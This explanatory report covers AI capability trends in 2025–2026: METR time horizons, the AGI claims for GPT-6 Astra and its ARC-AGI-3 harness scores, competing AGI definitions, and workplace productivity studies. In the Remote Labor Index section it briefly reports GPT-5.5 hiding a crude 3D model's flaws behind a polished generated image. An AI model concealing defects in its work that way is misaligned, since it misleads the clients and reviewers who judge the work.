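Reliability has risen more unevenly than the headline 50% horizon. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. Opus 4.6 was better at occasionally finishing very long tasks but hardly better at dependably finishing short ones. Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon to 3.1 hours, and METR says the two trends are similar over longer periods. But the first of Karpathy's nines is 90%, and METR publishes nothing above 80% because a few broken tasks would dominate the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is too unreliable to take seriously. Nobody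 has good measurements at the level of reliability that many employers would want.

People aren't perfectly reliable either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR bases its human times only on people who succeeded, which leaves out what the failures show about how hard the tasks were. If skilled people complete only 60% of eight-hour tasks, an 80% standard requires models to be more reliable than people. Judged against actual human success rates, the models could be closer to human performance on long tasks than the 80% column suggests.

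The choice of tasks is a bigger gap. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to colleagues. The November update tried to measure this by including work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from companies' internal data that horizons on real research work are much shorter and growing more slowly.

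These results are what Marcus's argument would predict if training works best on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The trend lines therefore show that AI had not stopped improving, but they do not show how much of the improvement carries over to work that cannot be checked this way.

METR's time horizons also don't measure the ability Altman said was missing, which is learning on the job. METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained so that people and machines start with the same information. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelance contractor, who takes longer than someone familiar with the project. Because the tasks are unrelated, learning from one doesn't help with the next. Horizons could therefore keep doubling for a year without any model getting better at its job over a week of work.

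## GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI has arrived, September 2026

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index show how fast AI is improving, but neither sets a threshold for AGI. In September 2026, leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with GPT-6 Astra, but they named no test that it had passed. Outsiders can still compare these claims with Astra's published results and with researchers' definitions of AGI that predate the model.

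### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang had already declared once that year that AGI had been achieved, using a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman. In an interview released on 22 March, Fridman described AGI as a system that could essentially do Huang's job of starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether this was five, ten or twenty years away, and Huang replied, "I think it's now" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

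Huang then weakened the definition, noting that Fridman had required a billion dollars but "you didn't say forever". He had in mind an agent whose creation becomes an instant success and loses its users after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". By his own account, then, they could not do his job, which was what Fridman had asked about.

On 6 September Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining the term. Gary Marcus called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and Forrester thought it sounded more like marketing than measurement.

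Greg Brockman was more careful. At the briefing before Astra's launch on 3 September, he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report from the briefing that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

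Sam Altman had gone further in late 2025. An opinion piece by an NDTV executive quotes him as saying that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and "Okay, fine, we built AGIs", which would mean AGI arrived before Astra.

Brockman gave his clearest standard for AGI earlier in 2026, when he considered himself "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years and said it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That standard, unlike a "gray, fuzzy thing", can be checked with a test of computer use.

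### Learning a game without instructions

In its announcement, OpenAI highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The test consists of turn-based games, including a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games have no stated rules or goals, so the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

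A model earns points for solving a level in few moves:

Level score = (H / A)², up to a maximum of 1

H is the number of actions a good first-time human player needs, and A is the number the model takes. Only actions that change the game count, so time spent thinking does not lower the score. If H is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, one that takes 100 scores 1%, and one that takes 8 scores 100%, the maximum. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

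A model could score about 62.7% by finishing every level but taking 26% more actions than the human player on each, or by matching the human player on some levels and failing the rest. The score is therefore not the percentage of games that the model solved.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the game, but the model keeps only the notes it has written between moves. The Provider Adapter also uses two features of OpenAI's own service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and the other condenses older material when the record grows long.

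Astra's scores depended much more on the harness than on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. The adapter also made the test cheaper at every setting. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

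Preserving hidden reasoning does not seem to explain the whole gain. In the bottom row, reasoning was turned off, so there was presumably little to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Keeping a fuller record of what had already happened in the game probably helped too.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the strength of the higher figure. But the harness features alone cannot explain Astra's 99.9%, because an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% with the same two features in July, by OpenAI's own measurement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the official harness would still exaggerate the progress, since only Astra's score used the features. The like-for-like change from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7% without the features and from 38.3% to 99.9% with them.

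The adapter also satisfies the rule Chollet stated during that earlier dispute. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter also puts Astra in a position closer to that of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The 99.9% score is better for judging what a customer can get from Astra, but 62.7% is more useful for comparing companies because the Standard harness is the same for every model. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those stricter conditions.

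Astra also played efficiently. With the adapter and the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier comparison than the one The Decoder describes for scoring, which used the second-best of ten players. The result still surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few attempts. Astra kept unusually compact notes, recording positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game.

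### How much the games prove

Practice on similar games might explain part of such results. ARC-AGI-3's format became public in March, so developers of later models could train for it without ever seeing the test games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Claude Opus 5, which had nearly quadrupled the benchmark's record in July. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well on games with familiar rules but scored below the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. Although the finding concerns only Opus 5, it is a reason to want a similar private test of Astra.

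Small specialised systems can also do well at these games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the foundation's 2026 contest, the team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an offline entry. The contest may have used different games from those Astra played, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But nobody would call the winning entry AGI, so a high score on these games cannot by itself show that a system has general intelligence.

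ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games always respond in the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal. A manager who must decide which of several vague complaints to deal with first has neither predictable responses nor a fixed goal to work with.

### Mathematics, exam questions and computer work

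In an assessment dated 10 September, AGI Society collected other results that OpenAI had reported for Astra. OpenAI measured most of them itself, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's corrected set has only 43 problems, so Astra must have missed about one. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. The model doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can get credit for an argument that a mathematician would reject, though guessing would rarely produce the right answer.

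Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. Specialists wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, which have short or multiple-choice answers, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. Astra scored 57.2% with tools. Few people could approach that score, because nobody is a specialist in so many fields. Falling short of 100% is therefore not evidence that Astra is below the human level. The score also doesn't show that Astra could do a specialist's job, which is mostly work other than answering exam questions.

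OSWorld 2.0 is closer to ordinary work because the model has to operate software through a screen, mouse and keyboard. In the original OSWorld, a script checked afterwards whether the computer's files and settings were right, so a model got no credit for describing the correct steps. Astra scored 72.6% on version 2.0. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original study, but those tasks were different, so the scores do not show that Astra has reached human level.

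The 72.6% score is relevant to Brockman's earlier standard, because a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer should lose less than a quarter of the marks on a test of using one. OpenAI reported even lower scores on AutomationBench (41.4%) and Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps (59.3%).

### The mathematical proofs

OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the statements about AGI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed. AGI Society points out that the proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra. OpenAI then used Astra to translate the proof into a form that a computer can check. The result may show that one of OpenAI's models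 is remarkably good at mathematics, but Astra did not achieve it alone.

As of 10 September, the proof had not been independently checked. In December Faisal still called it "reported" and described it as a proof about the forced equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Both supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed an outside check with three independently written programs, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Zvi also reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved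 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic later cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A Lean check is strong evidence that the steps are valid. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, because a small difference in a definition can make a hard problem easy.

If these proofs hold, they answer some doubts about creativity, but they do not meet Demis Hassabis's harder test of coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, because people had posed all of these problems. But Root.cz also reports that many of the November results share one mathematical framework, based on the geometry of tensors. If the models worked out that framework themselves, they invented a new tool as well as solving old problems. That would bring them closer to Hassabis's standard, though still well short of a new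 physical theory.

### GPT-6.2 and its rivals

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of the cost. It also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam.

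IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score in that comparison covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced Fable. This difference probably doesn't change the order. If the older Astra's 59.3% is on the same scale, Fable scored about 59%. Full marks on the nine missing tasks would have raised that to about 62%, still 2.5 points behind.

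The new Astra scores 62 points on the Intelligence Index, three behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and two ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Astra and Fable are level on Epoch's index (Zvi, in *AI #195*).

The models' ranking on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. Both scores below for the older Astra come from ARC Prize's report on that model. For the other models, the high scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the Standard scores from Faisal.

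| Model | Highest score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The best models' scores in the left-hand column are now too close to 100% to distinguish between them. Their scores in the right-hand column still differ meaningfully, and Claude leads by eleven points. ARC Prize plans to release a new test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

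OpenAI reports that, on a test of financial and statistical analysis, the new Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five independent attempts. An employer might accept that level of reliability from an assistant whose work somebody checks, but hardly from one who works unsupervised. Higher scores also don't guarantee a more useful product. In *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways a step back in usefulness, and he still mostly used an older Claude model. That is one writer's preference, but tests of general ability rarely measure the usefulness he found lacking.

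### Applying the definitions

Neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a standard, so AGI Society compared Astra's results with the proposed tests it reviewed. Some require a body, such as the coffee test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Others require acting in the real world for a long time, such as the robot student test, in which a machine must enrol at a university and earn a degree.

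The society found evidence for Astra on several proposed components of general intelligence, but said nobody had directly evaluated the model on others. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

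OpenAI's own charter sets a higher bar, requiring systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its test that compares models' work on professional tasks with experts' work. On an internal successor to GDPval, the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the old one, but that gain does not show whether either model outperforms people.

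Physical work makes the charter's standard even harder to meet. Suppose that 40% of all pay goes to physical jobs, such as nursing and building. Software alone would then have to outperform people at five-sixths of the remaining work to cover half of the total. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

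Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a more gradual scale in 2023. It leaves out physical tasks and rates a system's breadth separately from its performance. The levels for a general system are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
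- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level in 2023, so Astra reaches at least that level. Astra would rank much higher on mathematics alone, but a general rating must hold across most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. To show that Astra reaches the Competent level, testers would need to compare it with skilled adults on a broad range of these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 includes a comparison with humans, but they were members of the public playing games that nobody had practised.

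In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors, including Marcus, defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory behind many IQ tests, they divided this standard into ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

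GPT-5's result is more than a year old and cannot be used to estimate Astra's total. It does show that the difficulty lies in storing long-term memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero despite getting full marks for mathematics. A model whose parameters stay fixed in use, and which still scores zero for storage, cannot score above 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs as a workaround for the lack of memory storage, whereas Brockman would accept written notes as memory. They could therefore agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

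### The case for and the case against

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, published the fullest argument that human-level AI already exists, in a comment in the journal Nature. They argued that people were asking too much of machines. General intelligence cannot require perfection or skill at everything, they wrote, because no person has either. They also argued that a system does not have to think as people do, and that a few absurd mistakes do not disqualify a model, just as optical illusions do not disqualify people.

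Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives a reason to expect such breadth from a language model. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can then attempt almost anything. He says a language model has no clean separation between language and reasoning. Human brains are different, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

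Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, objects to how much data models need to learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does, whereas today's models take in most of the internet. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answer this objection. Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn a new game, but only after training on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is a skilled researcher, so his first criticism comes close to describing human-level ability.

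Marcus's main objection, which he also made to GPT-5, is that models fail outside the range of their training. The examples that R&D World reports, such as mislabelled parts of an elephant and pictures with too many hands, come from a lecture in October 2025, so someone would need to test whether Astra makes the same mistakes. He also questions the goal of building AGI, saying, "Maybe we don't need AGI right now." His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins.

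Forrester accuses independent critics, particularly Marcus, of moving the goalposts. Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks's definition, answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They had agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Most adults can do one of the tasks, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, but almost none could write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which are also on the list. Forrester is right that this list goes beyond ordinary human intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage had published it well before Astra appeared, so Marcus did not raise his standard in response to Astra's results.

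Chollet objects to defining AGI by the work it can automate. NDTV paraphrases him as saying that a machine that automates routine tasks fits the definition of an assembly line, not of intelligence. Hassabis says that people are watering the term down, partly to raise money. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and colleagues could accept these points and still reject the conclusion that Astra isn't AGI, because they don't require a general intelligence to have every human ability.

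On the published evidence, Astra clearly meets only the definitions of AGI that earlier models already met. It is far more capable than those models and may meet one or two of the stricter definitions, but Huang and Brockman did not provide the evidence to show that it does.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Breadth: able to attempt almost any question | Met, as by earlier models |
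| DeepMind, Emerging level | Equal to an unskilled person or better across many non-physical tasks | Met, as by ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing as a person in conversation | Untested, though GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| Fridman, as Huang read it | Building a billion-dollar company that need not last | Untested |
| DeepMind, Competent level | Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Untested |
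| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Untested as a whole |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Untested outside its games |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Untested as a set |
| Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Not met, judging by 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Not met, unless notes count as long-term memory; total score untested |
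| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability, including new physical theories, and physical skill | Not met |

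## AI agents in workplaces and in AI laboratories, 2025–2026

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, but most of the results the company published for Astra came from games, mathematics problems, exam questions and set exercises on a computer. Other researchers have measured what people produce when they use AI at work, and whether AI can complete projects that clients have already paid a person to do. The evidence is best for programming, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record almost everything they do.

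### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

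That slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for the others, but neither estimate rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, a problem that grows as the tools become more useful. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so people who disliked working without AI had less reason to take part.

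Company records avoid that problem but have others. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the company's code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average.

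*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

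Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a heavy workload may lead someone to use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive. He and his colleagues think these methods are too strict, since they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

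Announcing the target did little by itself. Output rose by about 10% at the date of the announcement, and by less once the researchers allowed for each person's accumulated use of AI. The gain came as individual developers started using the tools and kept using them. The target still mattered, because most developers took up Anthropic's Claude Code in the months after the announcement. An executive can evidently get people to adopt a tool, but at this company the doubling took ten months of practice, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

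The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, so banks and insurers with decades-old software may benefit less.

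### From code to finished software

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It distinguishes three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that do a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

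| What the developer produces | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each step from writing code to customers using it. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might show a larger gain.

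A simple calculation explains much of the shrinkage. If coding takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the new length of the project is:

Time = (1 − s) + s / k

Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes five times faster. The other work still takes 70% of the original time and coding now takes 6%, so the project takes 76% as long as before. Instant coding would only bring that down to 70%. To halve the total, a company would also have to do the other work about 1.6 times as fast.

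Faster coding can add to the other work. If checking used to take 20% of the project's time, and the agent's code takes 50% longer to check, the total rises from 76% to 86% of the original time.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible formula, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human effort at the next step. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra people to handle it, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the formula is:

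Output = (½ x⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here x is the amount of material arriving from the previous step and h is human effort, both relative to their old levels. If h stays at 1 and x rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%, close to the 26% increase that unlimited material would bring. Further gains have to come almost entirely from the people at the next step or from automating that step too.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by automating reviews. AI reviewed 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also checked less thoroughly. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before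 without comment.

If the human reviews had been catching serious faults, quality should have suffered, but developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written code. This is mildly reassuring. However, the researchers could not count failures once the code was in use or tell whether it would be hard to change in three years, so nobody knows yet what the company lost by moving the bottleneck.

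### Whole projects for freelancers

Studies of programmers measure people working with AI, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance job to a standard a client would accept. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, sound effects and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a person needed 11.5 hours for the median project and charged $200 for it. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent passes if a majority think a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

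At the start, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news article in Welingelichte Kringen, reports that on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used to welcome its customers to the AGI era, passed 20.8%.

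Astra's score is the most direct published evidence that it fell short of the standard in OpenAI's charter. On about four-fifths of these projects, it did not even match the freelancers. But design and animation make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy, so Astra might do better on a representative sample of office work.

Some of the early progress came from changes in the test conditions. For the July results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers gave agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until the work passed its review. They also raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The jump from 15.8% to 41.3% is harder to explain this way, since the time limit was still 24 hours in November. The centre says the record has been doubling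 every three months, which fits the figures so far but can't continue past 100%.

The testers require human reviewers, and their results support that choice. An AI reviewer they tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid its flaws behind a polished picture from an image generator. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to see the flaws, and AI was bad at operating that kind of software. The same weakness could let poor work through in any company that uses AI to check AI.

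The July results also showed that agents were no more likely to fail on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons depend on agents failing more often at longer tasks, as they do in programming, so a time horizon of a working week in software does not mean that an agent can do a week of an architect's work.

A perfect score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out physical work, conversations with the client and jobs whose results take months to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), by two Epoch AI researchers, reviews this test and two similar ones and argues that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained to represent a whole profession. A freelance designer spends part of the week finding out what the client wants, but the index's tasks come with that already written down.

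### Adoption, profits and young workers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that almost 53% of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported US Census Bureau survey figures showing that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier.

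Large companies are further ahead with AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. A bottleneck could explain this, as could heavy spending on tools and training that has yet to pay off. The survey doesn't measure how large the effects were, so companies that already benefited may be benefiting more.

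AI might affect employment sooner than profits if companies stop hiring people for work it can do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford University, have used payroll records to follow young American workers. Their August 2026 update found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Beginners often get the routine tasks that AI does best, so one would expect AI to affect them first.

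Other researchers have also found a fall in junior hiring but doubt that AI caused it. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler that attributes the fall to exposure to remote work. The two explanations are easy to confuse because jobs that can be done entirely on a computer are usually open to both AI and remote work. If beginners are harder to train remotely, companies with remote staff might prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI.

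Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar age gap in Denmark, but it was no wider at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. This is evidence against AI as the cause, though not decisive evidence, since employees may use AI without encouragement and firms may hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve. The Budget Lab at Yale found little connection between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States. However, the review reports that employers are removing tasks AI can do from junior job advertisements, which remote work would not obviously cause.

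OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work rather than simply disappearing, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in these findings, but they are what one would expect if AI did parts of a project and people did the rest.

### Is AI a normal technology?

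Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted slow economic effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had major effects. They argue that inventing a method, developing products from it, first using those products and spreading them through the economy are separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings, the machines and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with especially slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

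The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that July in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast, since doctors and lawyers were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also thought AI would speed up its own development, which electricity could not do.

The figures since then partly support each side. Individuals adopted AI as fast as Alexander and his colleagues said, while releases, profits and employment have changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about supervision fits less well with the study by He and colleagues, in which reviewers had far more AI work to supervise and responded by approving more of it without comment.

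The reply is strongest when applied to AI research. If AI can improve AI, progress towards general intelligence depends on what happens inside a few laboratories, not on whether a bank reorganises its departments. Staff at these laboratories know the tools better than anyone, can change their working methods quickly and need no regulator's approval to do so.

### AI research with AI

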